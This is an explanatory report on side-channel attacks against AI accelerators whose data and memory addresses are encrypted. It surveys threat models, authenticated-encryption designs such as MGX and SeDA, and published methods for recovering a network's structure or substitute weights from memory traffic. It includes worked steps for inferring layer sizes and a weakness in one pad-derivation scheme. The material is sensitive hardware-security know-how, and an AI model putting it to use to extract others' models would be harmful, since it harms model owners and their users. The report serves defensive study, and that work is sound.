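# Off-chip side channels against AI accelerators when data and memory addresses are encrypted

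## What can an outsider observe when an accelerator runs a model?

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run neural networks fast. Common kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), neural processing units (NPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Few modern networks fit inside one of these chips, so most of the model stays in memory outside the chip (off-chip memory), and data move between the two while the model runs. An outsider may be able to watch this connection. The owner can encrypt both the data and the addresses, which are the numbers that identify the memory location for each request. Neither form of encryption changes how many bytes cross the connection or when they cross it.

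A side channel leaks information through how a computation runs rather than through its intended output. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) divides side channels into physical ones, such as timing, power draw and electromagnetic emission, and logical ones, such as memory access patterns (the sequence of addresses read and written). Because the attacker only observes, the program runs normally and returns the right answer, so the victim has little reason to suspect anything.

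### How a layer moves through the chip

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes an array of numbers, combines it with an array of weights fixed during training, and produces an output for the next layer. Accelerators mostly process one layer at a time. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the chip reads a layer's input and weights from off-chip memory, computes the output and writes it back, then reads that output in again to start the next layer. A layer boundary is the moment when one layer's work ends and the next layer's begins.

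All this data movement is necessary because on-chip memory is small. According to *TPU Deep Dive* (2025), each of the two cores in a TPU v4 has 32 MiB of vector memory, and the cores share another 128 MiB. The off-chip memory holds 32 GiB, more than 150 times the on-chip total. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* gives an example of a language model with 200 billion weights, at two bytes each, spread over 32 chips of this generation. Each chip's off-chip memory holds 12.5 GB of weights. Every step of text generation uses all of them, so all 12.5 GB have to cross the connection, which takes about 10 milliseconds.

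A layer's data crosses between the accelerator and off-chip memory in tiles, which are pieces small enough to fit in the chip's internal memory. The chip loads a tile, computes with it and then overwrites it with another. For a language model with little stored context to read, How To Scale Your Model suggests thinking of each layer as loading weights chunk by chunk and then discarding them. To avoid waiting for data, many accelerators split each internal buffer in two and fill one half while computing from the other.

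Tile sizes differ between layers because the best size depends on the layer's dimensions and on how much data the chip can reuse before fetching more. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (Banerjee, Wei and colleagues, 2021) attributes the uneven traffic of a running network to these differences. The connection alternates between busy and quiet periods in a pattern that depends on the model.

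### How big is one layer?

The convolution layer, the main building block of image-recognition networks, is the usual example because its traffic follows from a few numbers. Its input is a stack of *C* grids (for a colour photograph, one each for red, green and blue), each *X* values wide and *Y* high. The layer slides *K* small filters across that stack. Each filter is *R* by *R* values and reaches through all *C* grids, and each produces one grid of output. The stride *S* is how many positions a filter moves at a time, and the padding *P* is how many extra values surround the input on each side. Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, give the width of the output as

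*X′* = (*X* − *R* + 2*P*) / *S* + 1

and the height *Y′* follows in the same way from *Y*. The number of values in each array is then a simple product. The table works it out for two layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that much of this literature uses as a test case.

| Array | Number of values | AlexNet, first layer | AlexNet, third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | *X* · *Y* · *C* | 227 · 227 · 3 = 154,587 | 13 · 13 · 256 = 43,264 |
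| Weights | *R* · *R* · *C* · *K* | 11 · 11 · 3 · 96 = 34,848 | 3 · 3 · 256 · 384 = 884,736 |
| Output | *X′* · *Y′* · *K* | 55 · 55 · 96 = 290,400 | 13 · 13 · 384 = 64,896 |

(The first layer has a stride of 4 and no padding, the third a stride of 1 and padding of 1. The counts leave out one bias value per filter, and they leave out pooling, a shrinking step that many accelerators apply before writing the output.)

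Multiplying these counts by the bytes per value gives the traffic if each array crosses the connection once. Real traffic can be higher, since a chip short of memory may have to fetch the same input several times. The two layers look quite different from outside because the first layer's output is more than eight times the size of its weights, while the third layer's weights are about eight times the size of its input and output together.

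The third layer also illustrates tiling. Hua and colleagues ran their tests on CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator design from the chipmaker Xilinx, configured with two 128 KB weight buffers. The third layer's weights take up 864 KB at one byte per value, so the chip has to load them in at least seven pieces.

For a square input, someone who learned the three array sizes would have only three equations for six unknowns (*X*, *C*, *K*, *R*, *S* and *P*). They could narrow the possibilities because all six are whole numbers, designers favour a handful of values for most of them, and one layer's output has to match the next layer's input.

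### Which parts does the owner trust?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a program and its data from the machine's owner, operating system and other users. On the systems in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the processor encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the host's software never holds, and it detects tampering. The hardware also issues a signed report, called an attestation, so that a remote customer can check what is running before sending any secrets. These guarantees protect the contents of the data but do not stop the host from counting bytes.

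The usual threat model, the list of what an attacker can and cannot do, assumes that the inside of the accelerator chip is out of reach. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who cannot observe or manipulate anything inside the chip but can reach the memory and the wires leading to it. Hua and colleagues use a strict version that trusts only the accelerator, not even the host processor. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) also trusts the host processor and its caches, but lists the operating system, the hypervisor, malicious applications and anyone with physical access to the memory as possible attackers.

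"Off-chip" covers different kinds of hardware. In many small devices and consumer graphics cards, the memory sits in separate packages on a circuit board, where a probe can reach the wires. Large data-centre accelerators often stack the memory beside the processor inside one sealed package, which Lee and colleagues note rules out ordinary snooping on that link. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes Nvidia's threat model, which treats the PCIe connection between host and GPU as untrusted but excludes an attacker who opens the package to probe the memory inside. The same attack can therefore be easy on a smart camera but outside the threat model for a server.

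This report does not cover attacks that use power draw, electromagnetic emission or heat, or attacks on caches or circuits inside the chip. Shrivastava and Sarangi also exclude power, thermal and electromagnetic attacks, and Hua and colleagues exclude power and electromagnetic ones. These channels require different instruments and defences, and hiding memory traffic would not close them.

### Three people who might be watching

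Someone with physical access to the machine can tap the wires between accelerator and memory, for instance with an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its socket. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) describes what an attacker can observe on a GPU's memory bus: the address and time of every request, and whether it is a read or a write. From these, the attacker can work out how much data each step of the computation reads and writes. The paper assumes that the data themselves are unreadable. It focuses on devices in the field, such as self-driving systems, where an attacker can take one unit apart at leisure and use what it reveals against every other unit running the same model.

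**The hypervisor** is the software a cloud provider uses to divide one physical machine among several customers. Providers have ordinary reasons to count each customer's memory traffic, such as balancing load and meeting speed guarantees. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a malicious hypervisor could use the same counters to spy, and they name three places where such counters exist or could exist: the processor's last-level cache, the engine that moves data into and out of the NPU, and the memory controller. These counters record the number of bytes per interval but no addresses. The counts from a whole run form a bandwidth trace, which can be collected without opening the case.

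**A co-tenant**, another customer on the same machine, can keep the shared memory busy and watch for its own traffic slowing down, without any special privileges. On a shared NPU, according to Banerjee and colleagues, the attacker loses bandwidth in proportion to the size of the victim's request. What a co-tenant can observe depends heavily on how the provider shares the hardware. *SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes accelerators that customers rent in turns from those that several customers use at once. When customers take turns, a spy can compete with the victim's running job only for resources outside the accelerator.

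An attacker can learn about a GPU's memory use from those outside resources alone. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) put the attacker and the victim on separate GPUs in one server. The attacker's program only reads its own buffer in host memory repeatedly and times the reads. When the victim's GPU moves data to host memory at 4 GB/s, the attacker's reads take a median of 80 nanoseconds longer if the data is spread over many memory pages than if it stays within a small region. The delay therefore depends on how many different pages the victim touches, not just on bandwidth. From control experiments, Song and colleagues infer that the delay comes from extra memory reads by the hardware that translates the GPU's addresses, which can store only a limited number of translations at a time. They could not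 observe the translations directly.

The attack requires sustained writes to host memory, such as those from a model that is too big for its GPU and keeps part of its data on the host. Song and colleagues could measure no leakage from a production serving system with bursty transfers. *PAGE404*, also from 2026, reports a related attack in which one customer identifies the architecture of another customer's language model running on a separate partition of the same GPU.

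### What each observer gets, and what encryption takes away

Every memory request has five observable features: its data, its address, whether it is a read or a write, the number of bytes it adds to the traffic volume, and its timing.

| Observer | Data values | Addresses | Read or write | Volume | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the memory connection | Visible, **until data encryption** | Visible, **until address encryption** | Visible, **unless the address scheme hides it too** | Visible | Visible for each request |
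| Hypervisor reading counters | Not in the counters | Not in the counters | Visible if reads and writes have separate counters | Visible | Visible, as finely as the counters allow |
| Co-tenant timing its own traffic | Hidden | Hidden, though the number of pages touched may show | Hidden | Estimated from the slowdown | Visible as busy and quiet periods |

The bold cells, all in the top row, are the ones that encryption hides. Data encryption, usually in counter mode, hides the values but not the other four columns. Address encryption hides the location and, depending on the design, the read-or-write label. In their 2021 attack, Banerjee and colleagues assume a scheme strong enough that the attacker can observe only bandwidth.

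On a machine without a TEE, the hypervisor doesn't need counters because it can read the customer's memory directly. Encryption blocks that direct access, but the hypervisor can still use its counters. Encryption takes nothing away from a co-tenant, which never had access to the data or addresses.

### What is there to steal?

Horváth and colleagues list three targets in a deployed network: its weights, its architecture and its users' inputs. Architecture here means the number, type, size and connections of the layers. Weights and inputs cross the connection as data values, so encrypting the data protects them directly. But the sizes and order of the transfers reveal the architecture, and a probe or a counter can record these without reading any of the data.

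Weerasena and Mishra give three reasons an owner may want to keep a model's structure secret: the design can be valuable intellectual property, knowing it makes other attacks on the model easier, and on a shared accelerator it can reveal what a customer is using the model for. A thief can also use the structure to copy the model. In the method Banerjee and colleagues describe, the attacker sets up an untrained network with the victim model's dimensions, sends the victim model many queries, and trains the new network on the answers until it is about as accurate as the original. Knowing the structure also helps an attacker recover the weights. Every attack in the survey by Horváth and colleagues that recovers weights from physical side channels either extracts the structure first or assumes that the attacker already knows it.

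Hu and colleagues quantified the second of those reasons. They made adversarial images, each altered so slightly that a person would barely notice but designed to make a classifier give a particular wrong answer. They succeeded in 14.6% to 25.5% of attempts without knowledge of the victim model's structure, and in 75.9% when they built the attack on the structure they had extracted from the bus. That is a large gain from information that many people would think harmless, though the figure comes from image classifiers of 2019 and does not carry over to today's language models.

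Hua and colleagues treat a model's structure as public from the start. A company that serves a model whose design anyone can download likewise loses nothing if an outsider learns that structure, but the outsider may still learn something about its users. *SESAME* lists memory bandwidth and address patterns as threats to a private model but not to a private input. This makes sense for an image classifier, which does the same work for every picture, but a language model does more work for a longer answer. *CloakLM* (2026) fairly calls the properties that co-tenants can learn from timing attacks coarse, giving a model's size and architecture as examples. But Song and colleagues estimated the length of individual answers, with a rank correlation of 0.99 against the true lengths. For models that refuse briefly, they could also tell whether the model had refused someone else's request, with a balanced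 accuracy of up to 95.5%.

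## What does encrypting the data protect?

Someone with a probe on an unencrypted connection can copy a model's weights and its users' inputs. Encryption prevents this, but how well it works and how much overhead it adds depend on how the chip applies the cipher. The cipher is nearly always the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which turns 16 bytes into 16 scrambled bytes under a secret key that never leaves the chip.

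The obvious way to encrypt the data is to run each block through AES as it leaves the chip and decrypt it when it returns. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why designers avoid this. First, identical blocks encrypted under the same key produce identical ciphertext (the scrambled output), so a long run of zeros in memory would appear as the same 16 bytes repeated. Second, this method is slow because the chip can't start decrypting until the data arrives.

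### A new pad for every write

Counter-mode encryption avoids both problems because the data never pass through AES at all. The chip encrypts a counter instead, which consists of the block's address and a version number that goes up each time the chip writes to that address. The result is a string of random-looking bits called a pad. The chip then combines the pad with the data by exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In the notation of Hua and colleagues, with *U* for the data, *V* for the ciphertext and ‖ for joining two numbers end to end,

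*V* = *U* ⊕ AES(key, address ‖ version)

Applying the same pad again recovers the data. If the data are 0110 and the pad is 1011, the ciphertext is 1101, and 1101 ⊕ 1011 gives 0110. To compute the pad for a block, the chip needs only the block's address and current version number. It can do this while the data are still on their way, which hides most of the decryption delay.

Including the address gives two blocks with the same contents different pads. The version number does the same for two values that the chip writes to one address at different times. Suppose the chip wrote *U*₁ and later *U*₂ to one address without changing the version. Both would get the same pad, and an attacker who recorded both ciphertexts could XOR them:

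*V*₁ ⊕ *V*₂ = (*U*₁ ⊕ pad) ⊕ (*U*₂ ⊕ pad) = *U*₁ ⊕ *U*₂

The pad cancels out, so the attacker doesn't need the key. This mistake would expose much of a neural network's data, because many networks apply a step called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Wherever *U*₁ is zero, the right-hand side is *U*₂, unencrypted.

The version number can be public, because the scheme's security depends on the number never repeating for a given address and key. It must be long enough not to run out. *Reducing the Overhead of Authenticated Memory Encryption* (Yitbarek and Austin, 2018) notes that a version number that wraps around to zero causes old pads to be reused, so designers typically choose 56 or 64 bits. If a version number does reach its limit, the chip has to re-encrypt the memory that number covers under a new key.

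### Tampering and freshness

Encryption doesn't stop anyone from changing the data. In counter mode, an attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted value, so someone who knows where a weight sits could reverse its sign without knowing the weight. To detect such changes, the chip computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that depends on a second secret key, and stores it with each block:

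MAC = *H*(key, *V* ‖ address ‖ version)

Here *H* is a keyed hash, a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. When the chip reads the block back, it recomputes the tag and rejects the block if the result differs from the stored tag. Because the tag depends on the address, the chip also rejects a valid block that an attacker has moved to another address. The first version of SGX, Intel's TEE for processors, used 56-bit tags, which are short by cryptographic standards. But an attacker can test a guess only by submitting it to the chip, and Yitbarek and Austin cite an estimate that a successful forgery would take two million years.

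An attacker can get around these protections with a replay attack, which puts old data back into memory. The attacker copies a block along with its tag and version number, waits until the chip has written a newer block in its place, and then restores all three. The old ciphertext decrypts correctly with the old version number, and the old tag matches. An attacker could use this to restore a model's weights from before its owner corrected a fault. Preventing replay requires freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the latest value written. Encryption can't provide freshness, because an old ciphertext is as genuine as a new one. To tell them apart, the chip needs a record of the current version that the attacker can't alter.

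Version numbers for a large memory don't fit on the chip, so the traditional solution is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. The chip stores the version numbers off-chip, along with tags computed over groups of them, further tags over groups of those tags, and so on up to a single root that stays on the chip. Restoring an old version number would then cause a mismatch at some level of the tree.

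### What the protection costs

The original version of SGX stored a 56-bit (7-byte) counter for each 64-byte block, which took 10.9% extra memory. The 56-bit tags took another 10.9%, for a total of 21.9% before counting the tree. For the chip in the previous section that holds 12.5 GB of a language model's weights, the counters and tags would each take about 1.4 GB.

For an accelerator, the extra traffic is a bigger problem than the lost space. In simulations published by Hua and colleagues in 2022, the traditional scheme increased memory traffic by an average of 36.1% when running neural networks and 40.4% when training them. Most of the increase came from version numbers, because checking one means fetching parts of the tree. An ordinary processor can keep recently used version numbers in a small cache, but an accelerator streams through so much data that it rarely needs the same one again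 soon.

Storing the same information more compactly can reduce the overhead. Server memory often has 64 spare bits per 64-byte block for correcting errors. Yitbarek and Austin put the 56-bit tag there with 7 bits to protect the tag itself, and used the tag to detect errors in the data. If a tag doesn't match, the chip flips each bit of the block in turn until it does, which takes at most 512 attempts for a single-bit error. They also stored the counters of neighbouring blocks as small differences from a shared starting value. Together, these changes reduced the overhead from about 22% to about 2%, but the design still needed the tree and still had to fetch counters.

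### Working out the version instead of storing it

A general-purpose processor has to store version numbers because it can't predict how often a program will write to a given address. An accelerator usually can, because a compiler plans the whole run in advance, including every transfer to and from memory. MGX, Hua and colleagues' scheme, uses that plan to calculate each version number when it is needed.

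The simplest case is a layer that writes its output once. The output's version number can be the layer's number joined to a count of the inputs processed so far, so the fifth layer's output for the thousandth input gets a number that no other write shares. The weights have a single version number that changes only when someone updates them.

Tiling takes a little more bookkeeping. In an example from the paper, the chip multiplies two matrices that it previously wrote with version *n*, and it builds up each half of the result in two passes:

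| Step | The chip reads | The chip writes |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | Tiles of both matrices, version *n* | Partial results for both halves, version *n* + 1 |
| Second pass | More tiles, version *n*, and the partial results, version *n* + 1 | Final results for both halves, version *n* + 2 |

The two halves can share a version number because they have different addresses. The chip only has to store one number for each array, and Hua and colleagues calculate that this takes 1 KB of on-chip memory for a 127-layer network. With 64-bit version numbers, a 1,000-layer network processing 1,000 inputs a second would take about 280,000 years to use them all.

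MGX stores no version numbers in off-chip memory, so an attacker has none to roll back and the hash tree is unnecessary. The tags still provide freshness because each one depends on a version number that the chip calculates. MGX also makes each tag cover more data. The CHaiDNN accelerator reads memory in 512-byte chunks, so one 8-byte tag per chunk is enough. These tags add 1.6% to the data, whereas an 8-byte tag for every 64-byte block would add 12.5%.

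In the 2022 simulations, the traditional scheme slowed neural networks by an average of 28%, while MGX slowed them by 4% (3.2% for running them and 4.7% for training). The 2020 preprint had reported less than 1% for MGX, but it tested only four image classifiers on one accelerator design, so the later figure is the better guide. The newer tests used models such as ResNet and BERT, an early language model that analyses text rather than writing it, and they don't measure the slowdown for a current chatbot.

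The saving requires the program that calculates the version numbers to run on a trusted processor inside the accelerator, and the customer needs an attestation that it is the right program. A bug that issued the same number twice for one address would bring back the repeated-pad problem. Irregular reads don't cause this problem because they don't change the version number, and the chip can write in any order as long as it writes to each address only once per version number.

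### SeDA and later designs

MGX still has to fetch tags, and it still needs enough AES circuits to keep up with the memory. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, tried to reduce both costs. They simulated 13 networks on two accelerators, one modelled on Google's first TPU and one on a Samsung phone chip, and compared the slowdown with that of an unprotected accelerator:

| Scheme | Data covered by each tag | Slowdown, server chip | Slowdown, phone chip |
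|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-style | 64 bytes | 22.04% | 21.10% |
| SGX-style | 512 bytes | 8.49% | 5.84% |
| MGX | 64 bytes | 10.93% | 10.95% |
| MGX | 512 bytes | 4.28% | 2.90% |
| SeDA | Varies by layer | Under 1% | Almost none |

The abstract's claim that overhead falls by more than 12% is fair only as a comparison with fine-grained schemes. Compared with MGX using 512-byte tags, the configuration its designers proposed for CHaiDNN, the gain is about three or four percentage points on the server chip and less than three on the phone chip.

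To store fewer tags, SeDA XORs all the tags in a layer into one, which is small enough to keep on the chip. But XOR gives the same result in any order, so an attacker could shuffle a layer's blocks without changing the combined tag. To prevent this, SeDA includes each block's position and layer number in its tag. A single tag can also cover all of the model's weights, but then the chip can verify them only at the end of the run.

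I have more doubts about the way SeDA saves on AES circuits.

AES produces 16 bytes of pad at a time, so a 64-byte block needs four pads, and earlier designs used four AES circuits side by side. Using one pad for all four 16-byte pieces would be unsafe. Xuan and colleagues show that an attacker could guess that the most common ciphertext value in the block stands for zero, recover the pad from that guess and decrypt the rest.

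Their solution is to compute one pad and XOR it with the round keys, which AES derives from the main key for its internal steps. This gives every piece a different pad with almost no overhead. They describe the round keys as inherently secure but don't prove that the resulting pads are, and the arithmetic suggests they are not. In the basic version of the scheme, the round keys are the same for every block in memory. If an attacker correctly guesses that two pieces of one block are both zero, XORing their ciphertexts gives the XOR of two round keys, which is also the XOR of the corresponding two pads in every other block. If the scheme uses 128-bit AES and the two round keys are consecutive, the attacker can even recover the main key from this value. The scheme therefore does not yet show that encryption can be secure with so little overhead.

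The 2026 co-design by Xuan, Xuan and colleagues builds on the same two ideas, one of which is deriving pads from round keys. Its abstract and introduction report a 12.3% speedup and an 87.6% improvement in energy efficiency over earlier protection schemes.

Tags can also waste traffic if the patches they cover don't match the tiles, because the chip has to fetch a whole patch to check its tag, even if it needs only part of the data. *S2Loop*, by Strzeszynski, Tong and colleagues, gives the example of a 12-by-12 array that one layer writes in 4-by-4 tiles and the next reads in 6-by-6 tiles. If each tag covers a 2-by-4 patch, the second layer fetches 48 values it doesn't need, plus 24 tags. With 2-by-2 patches it fetches 36 tags and no unnecessary values, which halves the total overhead if a tag is as big as a value. Their software searches for the best combination of tiles, memory layout and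 patches, and it sped up a protected MobileNet-V3 by up to 1.82 times. Its predictions of running time were within 7.3% of a detailed hardware implementation.

Kyungmi Lee's MIT doctoral thesis, *Towards Secure Machine Learning Acceleration* (2024), describes a secure accelerator that runs less than 4% slower and uses 16.5% more energy per multiply-and-add step. The protection takes up 8.1% of the accelerator's area. Lee, Das and colleagues continued this work in *Securing DNN Acceleration From Off-Chip Memory Vulnerabilities With Low-Overhead Authenticated Encryption* (2026).

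These designs protect the values in memory but don't address most side channels. Hua and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use memory addresses or timing, although they argue in their preprint that an accelerator with a fixed access pattern reveals little about its inputs. Both SeDA and the 2026 co-design exclude physical side channels, such as power and electromagnetic emission, that reveal a model's architecture. Strzeszynski and colleagues assume that nobody can use such channels against the inside of the chip. An overhead of 1% or 4% therefore covers only the secrecy and integrity of the data, and hiding the traffic would add to it.

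### When the same value gives the same ciphertext

Many processor TEEs don't use version numbers. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists AMD SEV, Arm CCA, Intel TDX and the version of SGX on Intel's Ice Lake server chips. They must encrypt large memories with fast access to any location, and version numbers would take up space and time. They use deterministic encryption, in which the ciphertext depends only on the key, the value and the address. Identical values at different addresses still have different ciphertexts. But if a program writes the same value to the same address twice in a row, the ciphertext doesn't change, and anyone watching can tell that the value was repeated. Without version numbers there is also no guarantee of freshness, since an old ciphertext put back at its own address decrypts normally.

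Such repeats carry some information about a neural network's weights, even though the weights are already in memory before the run starts. This is because the weights affect which intermediate results repeat. Yuan and colleagues found that these results, though they are floating-point numbers and should rarely coincide, often do so, mainly because of steps like ReLU, which turns all negative numbers into zero. Other steps squeeze a wide range of inputs into a narrow range of outputs, where rounding makes many of them equal.

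That information is too incomplete for an attacker to recover the individual weights, so HyperTheft generates different weights that do the same job. Yuan and colleagues trained a network on their own models, for which they knew both the pattern of repeats and the task. Given the pattern from a single run of an unfamiliar model, this network produces weights for a substitute model. The attacker needs to know what kind of input the victim model takes, such as chest X-rays, and whether it classifies inputs or predicts a number, but doesn't need to query it.

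In tasks with two classes, the substitutes classified 77% to 97% of test inputs correctly, compared with 90% to 98% for the original models. With ten classes, a single small substitute for a ResNet was right on 68% to 73% of inputs, but a vote among 21 such substitutes, all generated from the same recordings, was right on 91% to 94%. The substitutes also helped identify which examples had been in the victim's training data, with success rates of 57% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

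These results show that deterministic encryption can leak what a model has learned, but they don't demonstrate an attack on a commercial AI service. For the models that ran entirely inside a TEE, Yuan and colleagues simulated the recordings because the tool they wanted to use didn't work with current AMD firmware. They used a real attack tool on a larger image model, the Vision Transformer, but the TEE protected only some of its layers and the rest were public. All the TEEs were on processors rather than accelerators. An accelerator that uses counter mode correctly would not show these repeats, because every write gets a new pad.

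Chipmakers have made the ciphertext harder to reach. Intel TDX, for example, returns zeros when software outside the TEE tries to read encrypted memory. Yuan and colleagues point out that an attacker could still see repeated ciphertext by other means, such as a probe on the memory connection. They suggest adding a little random noise to a network's intermediate results before writing them to memory, so that equal values become slightly different. The idea is plausible because neural networks tolerate small errors well, but Yuan and colleagues did not test it.

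## What do readable addresses reveal when the data are encrypted?

Counter-mode encryption leaves addresses readable because an ordinary memory chip needs them to find the data. If an image classifier runs on a simple accelerator, an attacker can work out most of the model's structure from a probe's record of the memory requests alone.

In *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2018), Weizhe Hua, Zhiru Zhang and Edward Suh showed that readable addresses can reveal a network's structure even when the data are encrypted. Their attacker can feed inputs to the accelerator and watch its memory traffic, but can't decrypt it. The paper also describes an attack on the weights, which works only if the accelerator skips zeros.

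### Finding the layers

Each layer reads what the previous layer wrote, a pattern called a read-after-write dependency. So when the chip reads from an address it wrote to shortly before, the attacker can infer that a new layer has started.

The same record shows what kind of data each address holds. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, set out the rules: the chip only reads weights, it reads a layer's input at the start of the layer, and it mostly writes the output and rarely reads it back before the layer ends. Each array sits in one continuous block of memory, so the first and last addresses give its size. For the second and third layers of AlexNet, at one byte per value, the attacker would see this:

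| Layer | What the probe records | Size of the range | What it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Reads from range A, which the chip wrote earlier | 69,984 bytes | Input |
| Second | Reads from range B, which the chip never writes | 614,400 bytes | Weights |
| Second | Writes to range C | 43,264 bytes | Output |
| Third | Reads from range C | 43,264 bytes | Input, so a new layer has begun |
| Third | Reads from range D, which the chip never writes | 884,736 bytes | Weights |
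| Third | Writes to range E | 64,896 bytes | Output |

Counting bytes would be less reliable than measuring the range of addresses, because fetching the same input twice doubles the traffic but doesn't change the range.

Partial results can cause false alarms. In the previous section's matrix example, the chip wrote partial results and read them back within the same multiplication. An attacker could usually recognise this because the chip then writes to the same addresses again, which it doesn't do with a finished output.

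The method also works when layers don't form a simple chain. Some networks have bypass paths, which carry one layer's output past the layers in between to a later layer. The later layer then reads from an address range that the chip wrote several layers earlier, so the attacker can see where the bypass starts and ends.

### Two different layers with the same sizes

Knowing the size of each array still leaves some ambiguity, and AlexNet's second layer is a good example. The attacker already knows that its input is 27 values wide and 27 high, with 96 grids, because that is what the first layer produced. The unknowns are the filter width *R*, the number of filters *K*, the stride, the padding and any pooling. Call the width of the final output *W*. The two remaining sizes give

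*R*² · 96 · *K* = 614,400, so *R*² · *K* = 6,400

*W*² · *K* = 43,264

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *W*² / *R*² = 6.76, so the output has to be 2.6 times as wide as the filter. Since both widths are whole numbers, *R* must be a multiple of 5. A width of 5 works, and so does 10. A width of 15 would require 28.4 filters. A width of 20 would make the output 52 values wide, and at a stride of 1 that takes 22 rows of padding on every side, more than the width of the filter itself. Larger filters run into the same problem, which leaves two candidates:

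| | Real layer | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | 256, each 5 × 5 | 64, each 10 × 10 |
| Padding | 2 | 4 |
| Output before pooling | 27 × 27 × 256 | 26 × 26 × 64 |
| Pooling | 3 × 3, stride 2 | None |
| Output written to memory | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 | 26 × 26 × 64 = 43,264 |
| Weights | 614,400 | 614,400 |
| Multiplications | 448 million | 415 million |

Hua, Zhang and Suh also used timing. A layer's running time depends mainly on how many multiplications it contains, so they could discard candidates that should have taken much more or less time than the real layer. Timing doesn't help here, because the two candidates differ by only 7%.

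The next layer doesn't settle it either. The real third layer has 3-by-3 filters that span 256 grids. If the second layer were the alternative, the third could have 6-by-6 filters that span 64 grids, with a stride of 2. Both versions have 884,736 weights and the same number of multiplications.

Ambiguities like this one leave 24 candidate structures for AlexNet. The first layer has two versions that differ only in padding and pooling, the second and third layers together have two, the fourth has one and the fifth has six. The true number may be lower, because three of the six published versions of the fifth layer have 3-by-3 filters and 1,024 output grids, which gives them four times as many weights as the real layer. The size test should have ruled out those three, leaving 12 candidates.

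### Choosing between the candidates

The attacker can narrow down the list by training every candidate and comparing their accuracy. The 24 AlexNet candidates reached between 46.5% and 58.8% accuracy on images they hadn't trained on. The real structure reached 57.3%, and three others did slightly better. Training therefore doesn't reliably identify the original, but an attacker who only wants a good image classifier can use the best candidate.

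Training 24 networks in full takes a lot of computation, so Hua, Zhang and Suh tested whether a short training run would be enough. They used SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier that consists mainly of eight "fire modules". Each module has a layer of 1-by-1 filters that feeds two parallel layers, and the network joins their outputs. Three bypass paths connect modules that aren't adjacent.

The sizes allowed 329 combinations for the whole network. But designers of large networks tend to repeat one building block, and if all eight modules have the same structure, only nine candidates remain. The attackers trained these nine for three epochs (passes through the training data), compared with about 70 for the original network. By then, the accuracies differed enough for the attackers to discard the weakest.

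The drop from 329 candidates to nine comes from a guess about how people design networks, and the addresses provide no evidence for that guess. It's a good guess for most published models, but an owner who deliberately varied the modules would force the attacker to consider many more candidates.

### Why GPUs are harder

The accelerator in the 2018 attack ran one layer at a time and sent all of each layer's data across the connection. GPUs are less orderly. In *DeepSniffer* (2020, preprint 2019), Hu, Liang and colleagues tried to recover model structures from a GPU without knowing anything about the models in advance.

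On a GPU, software turns each layer into one or more kernels, small programs that the GPU runs in sequence. Hu and colleagues report in the preprint that a single convolution layer can become more than ten kernels, and that a typical network has between 65 and 1,500. Nvidia's software library can compute a convolution in seven ways and chooses among them during the run, so two similar layers may produce quite different traffic. The GPU's caches also absorb some reads and writes before they reach the memory connection. An attacker who sees a few hundred kernels can't easily tell how many layers the network has, let alone how big they are.

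The attacker does know when each kernel starts and ends, because the host processor and the GPU exchange messages about it over the PCIe connection. DeepSniffer records five things about each kernel:

- how long it ran
- how many bytes it read
- how many bytes it wrote
- the ratio of its input to its output
- how many kernels back the GPU wrote the data that it is now reading

Only the last of these requires addresses.

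These features often aren't enough to identify a kernel on its own. A ReLU step and a normalisation step, for example, both write as much data as they read. When Hu and colleagues classified kernels one at a time, they got about 30% wrong, and more than half wrong in deeper networks.

Hu and colleagues got better results by borrowing from speech recognition. A listener who mishears one word can usually work it out from the rest of the sentence, and the order of layers in a neural network is also partly predictable. A convolution is often followed by normalisation and then ReLU, while two consecutive layers that only multiply and add would be pointless. Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks and trained a sequence model on 80% of them. This model is a network that processes the kernels in order and takes the earlier ones into account. A second component, also standard in speech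 recognition, then searches for the most probable sequence of layers.

The error rate was the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the true number of layers. It was 4.0% for ResNet-34, 6.8% for the much deeper ResNet-152 and 14.4% for NASNet-large, which has an unusually complicated design. Adding random noise of up to 30% to the measurements raised the average error rate from 8% to 16%, so noisy traffic would make the attack less accurate without stopping it.

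### What the addresses add on a GPU

Addresses hardly help with identifying the layers. Hu and colleagues also ran the attack using only the volumes and running times. For the most complex of their random networks, the error rate was 12% without addresses and 10% with them. For simple chains, it was 6% either way.

Readable addresses matter much more for recovering the connections between layers than for recovering the layer sequence. For each layer, DeepSniffer compares the addresses it reads with the addresses that every earlier layer wrote. Any overlap means that the earlier layer feeds the later one. This works even when caches hide some of the traffic, because the attacker needs only part of it. Without addresses, DeepSniffer can reconstruct only networks whose layers form a single chain. Encrypting the addresses would therefore hide the branches and bypasses of a complex network but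 leave most of its layer sequence exposed.

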